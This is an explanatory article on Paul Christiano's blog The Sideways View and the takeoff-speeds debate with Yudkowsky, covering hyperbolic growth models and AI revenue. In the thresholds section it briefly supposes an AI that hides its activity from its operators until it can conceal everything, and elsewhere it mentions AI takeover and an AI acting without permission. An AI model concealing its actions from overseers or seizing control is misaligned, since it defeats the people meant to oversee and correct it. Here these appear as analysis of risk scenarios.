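# The Sideways View: Paul Christiano's blog on takeoff speeds, growth and ethics

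## The blog, its author and his earlier blogs

The Sideways View is the personal blog of Paul Christiano, an American researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Christiano published his technical work on alignment elsewhere and used this blog for other topics, such as how fast AI will change the economy, the long history of economic growth, when a person should keep a promise, and how evolution shaped pleasure and pain. Its most discussed post, "Takeoff speeds" (2018), argues that AI will transform the world gradually, before the most powerful systems exist.

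### Christiano's career

Christiano earned a doctorate in theoretical computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast on alignment research, dates the degree to 2017 and gives its subject as learning theory, the mathematical study of how machines learn from data. Christiano then joined OpenAI, where he led alignment research until 2021 and eventually ran the language model team. He did early work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training rewards the first model for answers that the second rates highly.

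In *AMA*, an online question session in April 2021, Christiano said he had left OpenAI largely because he wanted to work on more conceptual and theoretical problems. The *Timeline of AI safety* dates the founding of his nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, to the same year. He later joined the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department has since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. As a senior technical advisor there, he has worked on testing the most advanced models, including for abilities relevant to national security.

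Christiano returned to OpenAI in September 2026. According to its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, gave him a full seat on its board and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios, in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), reported only that he was joining both boards. He also sits on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the organization. He keeps his government post but recuses himself there from anything that concerns OpenAI and from all model evaluations. When he was appointed, he said alignment was still "a difficult technical problem" after a year in which AI's abilities had advanced very rapidly.

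### Rational Altruist and Ordinary Ideas

Christiano was blogging well before he joined OpenAI. His blog Rational Altruist, with the tagline "Adventures of a would-be do-gooder", was about how someone who wants to do as much good as possible should spend money and effort. It was running by July 2013. A post on AI and wealth was up by May 2014, and at least three more followed.

In one of these posts, Christiano recommends saving money now and giving it away later, because the best opportunities donors can identify in a few years will probably be better than the best they can identify this year. In another, he answers people who doubt that anyone can predictably affect the far future. He argues that if there is a good chance that people will at some point get an opportunity to exert predictable long-term influence, then anything that leaves them better equipped for it, such as ordinary investment,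 already has a predictable, though indirect, effect on the far future. The argument works even if nobody knows today what the opportunity will be, but it requires the resources to stay with people who will use them well, which is a large assumption over very long periods.

Christiano thought such an opportunity might be near because of AI. He observed that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world, but he thought that whoever held resources shortly after human-level AI arrived might shape what followed for a very long time. He gave human-level AI "more than a 1-in-5 chance" of arriving in his lifetime. By 2023 he thought there was about a 30% chance that AI as economically important as cheap simulations of any human expert would arrive within ten years.

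The most detailed proposal on the blog is "Certificates of impact", a scheme for funding good deeds. Anyone who does something good can declare that they own a certificate for it, and participants agree to treat owning the certificate as equivalent to having done the deed. If nobody trades, the scheme works like ordinary charity. With trading, a donor who is bad at spotting promising projects can wait to see which ones worked, then buy those certificates from the people who carried them out. The prospect of a sale gives people with good ideas and little money a reason to start. The scheme depends on buyers sincerely caring about owning the certificate, since it brings them nothing else.

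On The Sideways View, Christiano kept writing about how to fund things that many people value, most clearly in "Moral public goods". He also kept writing about technological progress, which he had suggested might be among the most efficient ways to make the world richer, though he admitted he had little quantitative support for this. A third subject is ethics. In "The golden rule", he traced most of his moral intuitions to the maxim of treating others as you would like them to treat you, and set out to explore how such a widely shared principle had led him to unusual views.

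Ordinary Ideas was a separate and more technical blog. In April 2012 Christiano proposed "indirect normativity" there. Since nobody can write down human values in full, the proposal defines an AI's goal as whatever a person would conclude after thinking about the question for a very long time under ideal conditions. This was already alignment research, and his later technical blog is a more natural successor to it than The Sideways View is.

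### "Altruism and profit"

One post from Rational Altruist shows how Christiano argued in these years. In *Altruism and profit*, Christiano (2013) argued that altruists should be willing to fund work that also makes a profit, such as corporate research or a technology startup. He often heard the reply that markets already reward innovation, so if another dollar of research were worth spending, the company would have spent it. He had some sympathy with this reply but found the arguments for it too weak to support its conclusion. He treated the matter as an empirical question and, because he was uncertain of the answer, thought it very unwise to rule out profitable projects.

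The reply does have a gap, because a company invests until the next dollar would no longer pay off for the company, without counting the benefits to other people. For example, *Self-driving cars as a target for philanthropy* (Christiano, 2013) lists fewer accidents, lower costs and saved time among the gains from self-driving cars, and notes that carmakers have little incentive to introduce the cars faster than customers demand them. A donor who pays for testing or lobbying could bring those gains forward. The market objection still holds where the company can charge for most of the good it does, or where the donor's money only replaces what an investor would have put in anyway.

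In early 2016 Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be open to the public in ten US cities by July 2023, and he lost. By 2026 the operator Waymo listed eleven cities, though a few of them may still have had waiting lists. Private companies therefore reached that goal some years later than he had guessed. This barely changes his 2013 argument, because a donor needs to know how many years extra money would have saved, and the arrival date alone doesn't show that.

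### The Sideways View

The Sideways View was running by November 2016, when "Integrity for consequentialists" appeared. By then Christiano also had a blog, first called AI Control and later AI Alignment, for proposals on how to train and supervise AI. In *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, he describes it as speculation on the design of safe and efficient AI systems, written with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The Sideways View covered his other subjects, which Robert Wiblin described as "a wide range of other interesting topics" when introducing him on the 80,000 Hours podcast, according to a transcript on Hugging Face.

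The blog covers a wide range of subjects. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), posted on 24 February 2018, argues for gradual change. That July, *The elephant in the brain* (Christiano, 2018) reviewed the book of the same name, whose thesis is that people's brains pursue self-interest while hiding this from them. Christiano called it the most cheerfully cynical book he had read. *Moral public goods* (Christiano, 2020) discusses charity and redistributive taxation. The posts followed no fixed schedule or series. The latest post with a secure date, from 21 March 2021, is about offsetting the harm done by eating eggs.

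*EA reading list* (Ngo, 2020) mixes posts from Rational Altruist and The Sideways View in a single list, and they do read as one body of work. The list includes "Surveil things, not people", "On SETI", "Eight unusual science fiction plots" and "Messages to the future". Christiano also discussed the subject of the last post in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), which covers whether people today could leave behind anything that would reliably help intelligent life if it evolved again millions of years after humanity died out.

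### AGI, takeoff and consequentialism

Three terms recur in the posts. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. A chess program doesn't qualify however well it plays, because it can't draft a contract or plan an experiment. *Superintelligence* means an AI far better than the best people at nearly all such tasks.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI's effects on the world grow from modest to overwhelming. People in the field disagree about how abrupt it will be. In a fast takeoff, weaker AI changes little until one later system or project suddenly changes everything. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems have already transformed the economy by the time the strongest ones appear. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, which he defines by how quickly world output doubles.

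*Consequentialism* is the ethical view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. If a man has promised to help a friend move house and then gets the chance to do something more useful that day, many people would say he should keep his promise. A consequentialist has to consider the consequences of breaking it, including those of being a person who breaks promises for such reasons. Christiano's posts on honesty start from this difficulty.

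### Corporations as a comparison

Takeoff raises the question of whether anything like a superintelligence has existed before, and people often suggest that large companies qualify. The essay "Corporations vs. superintelligences" comes from Arbital, a site for explanatory articles, and its argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's, not Christiano's. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known critic of Christiano's views on takeoff.

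Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* accepts the comparison only for tasks that divide well among many people. A company far outperforms any individual at such tasks. Boeing, for example, designs better aircraft than a single Boeing engineer could. The advantage mostly disappears when a task doesn't divide. If a company the size of Microsoft had been told to play Go in 2010, it could have chosen its strongest player, but would still have lost to the world champion. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a worldwide team of players who voted on their moves.

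Yudkowsky adds differences that matter more for danger. A company can't think faster than its employees or redesign their brains, whereas an AI might run much faster, copy itself and improve itself. Companies also live among other companies, governments and a public of similar intelligence, all of which can resist them, and their directors are humans, most of whom would refuse to destroy the world to raise the share price. He concludes that the tameness of corporations doesn't show that superintelligence would be tame.

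One objection is that this underestimates groups. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes superintelligence that comes from speed, from quality of thought and from many minds working together, and AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, considers corporations strong examples of collective intelligence. But Bostrom reserves "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more powerful than any present human group, so the objection affects what we call existing groups more than it affects the conclusion.

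Yudkowsky's point about rivals is a weaker part of his comparison. An AI escapes competition from equals only if it pulls well ahead of every other AI, which he says depends on how quickly its improvements build on each other. If Christiano is right about takeoff, many other systems would be almost as capable as the first very powerful one when it arrives, so its position would be more like a company's in that respect. The other differences, such as speed and copying, would remain either way.

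### How the discussion moved to the forums

Readers mostly argued about The Sideways View on other sites. Christiano and others crossposted his essays to LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and to the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They posted either the full text or a link with a short summary. Each copy had its own comment thread and readers. The index of posts on the EA Forum's *Paul Christiano* page lists "Integrity for consequentialists" with 186 points and 18 comments, and a link to "Takeoff speeds", posted in March 2018, with 4 points and no comments.

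Critics found that post through LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, where Christiano shared a link and a summary. He wrote that he didn't feel he understood the case for fast takeoff and asked supporters of that view to explain it. Staff at MIRI answered a later thread with brief notes and apologized for not having time to write a thorough response. In September 2021, Yudkowsky responded at length, typing comments into a chat as he read the post. He and Christiano then debated the subject directly, and the transcript appeared on the forums that November.

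The following spring, the debate reached a wider audience through Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. His post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents Christiano as heir to the economist Robin Hanson, who had defended gradual change against Yudkowsky in 2008. Someone who reads only The Sideways View gets Christiano's opening statement from 2018 and misses most of what he and his critics said afterwards.

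## Long-run economic growth and the definition of slow takeoff

Christiano measures takeoff by how quickly world output doubles, a choice best understood through his reading of economic history. In the post "Hyperbolic growth", he grants that growth has been slowing for about forty years, but he thinks "the smart money is on acceleration eventually continuing". Over thousands of years the world economy has tended to grow faster as it got larger, and he gives that long record more weight than the recent decades.

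### How output feeds back into growth

Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), which Scott Alexander based on a conversation with Christiano, describes the mechanism. For most of history, people who found a better way to grow food had more children rather than a higher standard of living. Each child also had a small chance of inventing something, so more people meant more inventions, which led to more food and still more people. Each round of this loop took less time than the one before.

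One equation captures the pattern:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Here Y is world output, a sets the pace of growth, and b measures how strongly the growth rate depends on output. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. If b is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If b is above zero, the rate rises with output and growth is hyperbolic, with each doubling taking 1/2^b times as long as the one before.

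The simplest case is b = 1, where the growth rate is proportional to output. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, from a research group that studies evidence about the future of AI, finds roughly this relationship in estimates of past world output. The solution is Y = Y₀/(1 − t/T), where Y₀ is output at the start and T = 1/(aY₀) is the time at which the curve reaches infinity. If T is 32 years, the economy starts out growing at 1/32, or about 3% a year, and then doubles as follows:

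| Doubling | Years it takes | Years since the start | Output, compared with the start | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 16 | 2 times | 4.4% |
| Second | 8 | 24 | 4 times | 9% |
| Third | 4 | 28 | 8 times | 19% |
| Fourth | 2 | 30 | 16 times | 41% |
| Fifth | 1 | 31 | 32 times | 100% |

An endless series of ever shorter doublings then has to fit into the one year that is left.

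Output still becomes infinite with a lower b, but later. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted an equation of this kind, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He estimated b at about 0.55, which makes each doubling take roughly two-thirds as long as the one before. His median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years.

### Why growth leaves the curve

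No economy can produce an infinite amount, so growth must eventually fall below the curve. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and jokingly predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population left that path in 1961, according to Slate Star Codex. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Nielsen's *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) reports a hyperbola that matches world output from the year 1000 to 1955. The fitted numbers imply infinite output in about 1972, so the economy had to leave that curve soon after 1955.

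Physical limits would eventually stop even ordinary growth. *This Can't Go On*, a post on the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, cites a calculation that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, within 2,500 years people would need all the energy that the stars in our galaxy produce. The equation therefore cannot describe the whole future, but the doublings in the table multiply output only 32 times, and it is much harder to show that any physical limit would prevent that.

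Alexander attributes the slowdown since about 1960 to extra output no longer leading to more people. Population growth has a limit even when food is plentiful, and in the twentieth century couples began having fewer children than they could afford. The extra output went into machines instead, and "tractors can't invent things". In the equation, b fell to around zero.

AI might raise the growth rate again, because money could then buy more computers running more AI researchers. Alexander doubts that tools that only assist human researchers would be enough. If one such tool doubles a researcher's progress, a second copy won't triple it.

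This explanation fits the timing, but it is one of several possibilities. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which published Roodman's essay, dated the period of steady growth from 1900. It argued that 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another acceleration, particularly when economists aren't certain why growth sped up before.

### Doubts about the historical record

In his 2020 essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel checked the sources of the premodern figures. A classic 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer had used population data to argue that growth was hyperbolic. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

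Garfinkel also fitted the growth equation to population figures up to 1700. His estimate of b fell between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes plain exponential growth, though he put little weight on the result because the data were poor. He was confident that growth had sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, and thought a one-off transition explained this at least as well as a hyperbolic trend going back to the start of farming.

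In his reply in the comments, Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were probably too noisy to use, and he showed how much the evidence for acceleration depends on them. If population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same rate would imply 13,000-fold growth over the preceding 10,000 years. That is far too much, so growth must have been slower earlier. But if the figure for the year 1 is wrong and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which is much more plausible, and most of the evidence for acceleration in that period disappears.

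He gave up that piece of evidence but continued to defend the curve. The main rival model, in which the economy grew exponentially in three phases with jumps at the start of farming and industry, has more parameters to adjust. He argued that it still fits the years after 1500 terribly, even though they have the best data. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries needn't look like a sum of exponentials. He also pointed out that industrial societies differ greatly from farming ones in energy, transport, education and organized research.

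Christiano thought such a long list made a sudden change less likely, since someone would have to explain why all these things changed together. Garfinkel replied that they did change together, within a few centuries, and perhaps triggered one another. He mentioned the economic historian Robert Allen's account of England, where trade raised wages, high wages made labor-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal powered them.

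The Industrial Revolution is the hardest case for the hyperbolic reading. According to Alexander, Christiano thinks output stayed on its old curve but began growing faster than population could, so people became richer instead of more numerous. Nielsen also finds no break, but he plots one divided by output, which squeezes the large modern values close to zero, where even a big departure from the line is hard to see.

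Roodman ran a more demanding test, fitting his model only to data up to 1700 and then simulating what came next. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and similar tests for 1870 and 1913 also put output above the 90th percentile. He concluded that nineteenth-century growth had broken with the past. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than his model predicts. Both findings count against a single smooth curve, even though Roodman said he mostly agreed with Christiano in the exchange.

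Christiano and Garfinkel disagree less about the future than about the past. Christiano said that all he took from history was "maybe, maybe not", which was enough to reject the assumption that the future will resemble the last few decades. Garfinkel thought that even if growth had jumped only twice, the odds of at least one more jump should be above 50%. Karnofsky similarly guesses in Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* that a replacement for the hyperbolic model would still show a good chance of explosive growth this century.

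The shape of past growth matters for the speed of takeoff. Growth that follows a smooth hyperbola passes through every rate on the way up, whereas a jump from one mode of growth to another could skip the rates in between.

### The four-year and one-year doublings

In "Takeoff speeds", Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He likewise expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. A four-year doubling requires average growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would mean far faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

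The word "complete" is essential because, unless output has been shrinking, any year in which output doubles is also part of a four-year period in which it at least doubles. The test therefore distinguishes slow takeoff from fast only if the four-year period must end before the one-year period begins.

The path in the table meets the definition of slow takeoff because its four-year doubling ends in year 28, before its one-year doubling starts in year 30. Any hyperbola with b up to 2 also meets it, because at b = 2 the one-year doubling starts just as the four-year doubling ends.

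An economy that jumps from 3% annual growth to 3,000% has a fast takeoff, because output does not double over four years before it first doubles within one. In the four years before the jump, output rises by less than 13%. Afterwards it doubles in under eleven weeks and multiplies by 31 in a year.

At AI Impacts, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo searched for past cases using longer intervals in the same four-to-one ratio. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but hadn't doubled in the 1,200 years before. He decided this didn't technically count, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then declined.

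*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that steady progress in AI can still fail to meet the definition of a slow takeoff. It divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. AI's part may grow smoothly for years while it is too small to affect the total, then overtake the rest very quickly.

A reply to the post calculates where the line between slow and fast takeoff falls if AI can substitute perfectly for human work. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI produces as much as humans. Total output has already doubled over the previous four years, as AI output grew from almost nothing to match human output, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces half as much as humans. Total output has grown by only about half over the previous four years,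 so the takeoff is fast.

Christiano raised a similar possibility in his exchange with Garfinkel, in which an automated sector doubles every one or two years. By the time it made up 10% of the economy, it would add about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it would add about ten. He thought this was unlikely to produce a fast takeoff by his definition, but considered it a more serious argument than those he had rejected in "Takeoff speeds".

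### "Slower takeoff means faster progress"

"Takeoff speeds" has a section headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Christiano means that AI has large effects sooner in a slow takeoff. People who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect a slow one mostly agree about the world after superintelligence, but disagree about the years before it. If superintelligence arrives in 2040, the economy of 2037 looks fairly ordinary in a fast takeoff, while in a slow one weaker AI has already transformed it.

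Yudkowsky called this wording disingenuous. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to arrive later, so they expect large effects to be further from today as well. On the graph he thinks is correct, the slow curve starts to rise shortly before the fast curve peaks, and it peaks later.

Christiano's claim holds if both sides agree on when superintelligence will arrive, and Yudkowsky is right that they often don't. The claim still corrects an easy misreading of "slow", which refers to how long the transformation takes, not how long the world has before it starts.

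### Output as a measure of AI's effects

Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that growth would reach 3,000% in a fast takeoff. He expects it to stay at around 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. He argues that regulation and slow adoption hold output to its trend, and that better AI won't build many houses where building them is illegal. In his view, a sufficiently powerful AI could act without permission, so the years of ordinary growth beforehand would give no warning. Astral Codex Ten points out that the measure would probably still work if someone could put a price on whatever the AI made for itself after humanity was gone.

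In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that world output is overrated as a guide to when powerful AI will arrive and how abruptly. He puts more weight on the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to change the outcome. Even without sudden extinction, this point may come before output accelerates.

In the discussion of the post, someone suggested that the Industrial Revolution's point of no return had already passed by 1700, when growth first seemed to be taking off. A reply argued that, at modern growth rates, this would be like US output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven before anyone said that growth had shifted to a faster mode, and that most people would notice something unusual well before the second doubling was over. This drew a concession that the Industrial Revolution supported the argument less than it had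 seemed to.

Prices cause a further problem, because economists calculate output using the prices of many different goods. If AI makes half of a basket of goods ten times cheaper and leaves the rest alone, the cost of the basket falls by 45%. If it makes the same half 10,000 times cheaper, the cost falls by almost 50%. An enormous technical advance may therefore barely show up in the statistics if some important goods stay expensive.

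Christiano chose output because it is a simple measure among the many consequences of powerful AI. It gives his forecast a definite test, and a doubling of output in four years would be hard to mistake for anything else. The lack of such a doubling is weaker evidence, because AI could become dangerous before then.

### When AI research could speed up growth

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, by Roodman's figures, growing about 3.7% a year. It has not come close to doubling in any four-year period since. Any sign of hyperbolic growth would therefore have to appear first in AI research or in the industries AI has automated, and economists have been studying when growth there would spread to the whole economy.

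*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for hyperbolic growth. The model has two feedback loops: progress in one field of research makes other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. The tendency for new ideas to get harder to find works against both. Growth becomes hyperbolic when the loops together outweigh that tendency, that is, when b rises above zero. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Tasks that AI can't yet do don't prevent this if automation advances quickly enough.

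The economists Trammell and Korinek place more weight on production. If machines could do all the work of making things, including more machines, growth would rise dramatically even without automated research. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough by itself to cause such a rise.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions how much adding researchers would speed up progress. Standard models assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds it up by the same proportion, without limit. In practice, research speeds up only if people can divide it into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Epoch AI still thinks automated research would probably cause an explosion in technology, but considers the usual evidence for this weaker than it looks.

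If world output reached infinity in six years, the takeoff would probably fail Christiano's test for a slow one. For output to follow a single hyperbola that starts at 3% growth, b would have to be about 5.6. The first one-year doubling would then begin after roughly five years, when output had risen by less than 40%.

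## Would weaker AI transform the world first?

The argument in "Takeoff speeds" depends on two premises. The first is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The second is that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military power as the stronger one. If both are true, weaker AI will have transformed the world before the strongest AI arrives.

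Christiano thinks most past technologies fit this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Much of his post responds to arguments that AI will be another exception. Robin Hanson, the earlier defender of gradual change, expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains. As Astral Codex Ten points out, machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, which makes Hanson's version less relevant than in 2008.

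### Yudkowsky's central objection

Yudkowsky grants that some earlier system will contain most of the parts of the one that matters, but he denies that it must have a comparable effect. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he complains that "Takeoff speeds" keeps relying on an intuition that a precursor with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact.

One of his counterexamples is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. It added only a little to existing AI techniques, yet it broke the trend in how well computers played Go. Another is the first nuclear reactor, built at the University of Chicago. An hour before it could sustain a chain reaction, the reactor was almost the same but produced hardly any power. He also asks where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's value.

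The environment can also add thresholds, where a slight improvement in an AI's abilities may completely change its behavior. For example, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, but that reason disappears once it can hide everything.

Christiano replied that he had no strong view about systems containing 90% of the technology. He compares systems by what they can do. If one AI could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, he expects that an AI built years earlier could have done so in a month, and would therefore have reached that power first. He attributed AlphaGo's success to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the standard. By the time AI is close to transforming the world, he expects the industry to have invested trillions of dollars and already made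 the easy improvements.

Yudkowsky doubted that AI funding would cover every promising approach. The Wright brothers' airplane depended little on the total spent on transport research, and a decisive AI prototype might likewise come from a neglected line of research in a well-funded field.

His examples show that continuous progress in design doesn't guarantee continuous progress in effects. They are weaker evidence of how often jumps happen when many well-funded groups are competing to produce the same effect, which is the case Christiano cares about.

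### Humans and chimpanzees

Human and chimpanzee brains are similar, but only humans build power stations. If a small improvement in AI can make a similarly large difference in ability, an AI slightly below the human level might be almost useless, and the premise that weaker AI would transform the world first would fail.

Christiano considers this the best argument for fast takeoff, but he thinks the analogy is weak. Evolution selected for reproductive success, not for usefulness or the ability to do science, whereas AI developers try to make useful systems. An AI at the chimpanzee's stage of development would therefore look nothing like a chimpanzee, and he thinks it could have given its owner a decisive advantage in the world of 2018.

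Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees are useless because their intelligence isn't general. Evolution reached humans by changing relatively few genes, and brains selected for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals could also master nuclear physics. He argued that a small change can therefore have such wide effects, whatever evolution selected for. He accused Christiano of observing that AI developers optimize for different things than evolution did and then assuming, without a worked-out model, that their progress would be smooth.

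In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Richard Ngo divides the dispute into two questions: whether simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and whether AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their systems. Christiano's response works best if the answer to both is yes, because evolution then missed easy improvements that developers will find early. If no such changes were available, as a comment on the post argues, our ancestors crossed a real threshold and larger neural networks might cross one too. If developers overlook some changes, they could stumble on a powerful one late.

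Ngo's view shifted only slightly towards a very fast takeoff. He also thought that settling the question would change little in AI safety work, since even Christiano's gradual takeoff is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

### Missing insights and thresholds of generality

Christiano doubts that general intelligence depends on one key insight without which AI will always be a poor substitute, because single insights have contributed relatively little to past AI applications. He asked people who disagreed for historical examples. Yudkowsky offered fission weapons, AlphaGo, the Wright brothers and transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. He also named AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which surprised specialists even after its predecessor had done so.

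This dispute is partly about the precursor premise. If the insight is missing, nobody can build the slightly worse version. Christiano accepts that individual projects often leap ahead when they adopt a good idea. He doesn't expect the leading projects to do this, because they have usually adopted the good ideas already.

There may also be a threshold of generality above which a system can keep learning until it masters almost anything. Christiano expects designers to cross it early, even if the resulting system is slower or more expensive, because generality is so useful. The first systems above the threshold would then be fairly weak. Yudkowsky found this "very plausibly true" but insufficient, because a team could give the weak system 100 times as much computing power, and it might become dangerous without years of economic change first.

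Steven Byrnes made a detailed case for a late insight in "Foom & Doom" (2025). He expects powerful AI to come from a new approach rather than from today's language models, and thinks very little research will separate that approach's first impressive results from superintelligence. In his view, a precursor would exist, but too briefly to transform the world. Critics in the comments found his reasons for expecting so short a gap unconvincing. Success with language models doesn't refute him, because he predicts that something else will overtake them.

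### Deployment delays and larger training runs

Companies take years to adopt new technology. A very capable AI might avoid this delay by reorganizing the work itself, so AI's impact could jump when such a system arrives. Christiano replies that systems of intermediate capability will take an intermediate time to deploy.

Yudkowsky again pointed to regulation, arguing that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would hardly get it to patients any sooner if approval takes years. Christiano listed industries where he saw more room for growth, including factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors, and thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build. The impact premise therefore depends on government policy as much as on AI.

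A jump could also come from training a much larger model all at once. Christiano responds that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth spending half as much on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, because the owner would have collected six months of enormous profits.

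This reply depends on both premises, since investors must see the opportunity and the cheaper model must be useful. Yudkowsky objected that it also assumes the owners can control the cheaper model, and that half the training yields something like half the ability. He allowed that an earlier company might make a fortune from superhuman translation, but thought this wouldn't help because the later system would be just as dangerous.

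### Recursive self-improvement

Christiano argues that before any AI is great at improving AI, some AI will be mediocre at it. Yudkowsky answered with the nuclear reactor again, where a tiny change can turn a chain reaction that dies out into one that explodes. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, the population falls to about 37% of its original size after 1,000 generations. With an average of 1.001, it grows to 2.7 times its original size over the same period, and to about 22,000 times after 10,000 generations.

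The comparison fits an AI working alone, whose improvements either do or don't build on each other. But human researchers are already improving AI, so the AI would add to existing growth. Christiano expects AI's contribution to start small, grow faster than the human one, and overtake it when the two are about equally fast. If human researchers take about a year to double what AI can do, AI will also take about a year when it overtakes them. He asked why AI would overtake them only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds.

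At the crossover, humans and AI together make progress about twice as fast as humans alone. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, an endless series of doublings would fit into two years. Christiano's gradual takeoff therefore leaves little time after the crossover, though far more than the hours or days in some of Yudkowsky's scenarios.

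Yudkowsky questioned whether anyone could measure the speed of AI research well enough to say when AI matched it. Christiano suggested tracking how much less computing power a given task needs each year, or how much better the results get for a fixed budget. He conceded that a fast takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research and then suddenly changed their minds.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's attempt to model this feedback. Early AI speeds up research a little, later AI speeds it up more, and the last stages take much less time than past progress would suggest. Davidson's best guess was that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to AI that can do them all, and that clearly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The estimate favors Christiano's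 picture, but the model assumes that ability rises steadily with computing power and better algorithms, so it can't rule out a missing insight.

### Coding assistants and AI revenue

In 2021 Christiano predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up programming very significantly before the most powerful AI arrived. OpenAI had just released Codex, an AI that writes code. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano thought it was a much better demonstration than anything before it, but still not useful.

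The assistants have since improved through many versions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete, judged by how long people need for them. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length used to double about every seven months, but doubled about every three and a half months for models from 2024 and 2025. That is tenfold growth a year instead of about threefold.

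Programmers also produce far more code. At Anthropic, staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimates from this that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers, though some colleagues disagree. Direct measurements are hard to get. METR (2026) cites two reports of self-reported productivity gains, one of about two times and the other of about four, but both reports urge caution.

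Christiano was right about the direction but too low on revenue. He guessed that Codex's annual revenue would quickly reach a level below $10 million and then double every year, which gives at most about $320 million by 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the annualized revenue of Anthropic's Claude Code alone at over $2.5 billion. Yudkowsky had said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two years would surprise him much, so the outcome hardly tests his view.

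In 2023 Christiano proposed a broader test, based on how much revenue AI earns before growth becomes explosive. He estimated that large, general AI systems would earn about $1 billion that year and thought they were on track for $10 billion within two or three years. On his view, revenue should rise to tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. Someone who expects a fast takeoff should expect revenue to reach a lower level before then. If that person thinks revenue is equally likely to stop in each tenfold step between $10 million and $10 trillion, revenue of $1 billion rules out a third of the possibilities and should multiply the odds of a slow takeoff by 1.5.

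By early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of more than $30 billion. On Christiano's scale, that rules out about 58% of the possibilities and raises the odds by a factor of about 2.4. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue growth at the leading companies was speeding up in 2026, mainly because of Anthropic.

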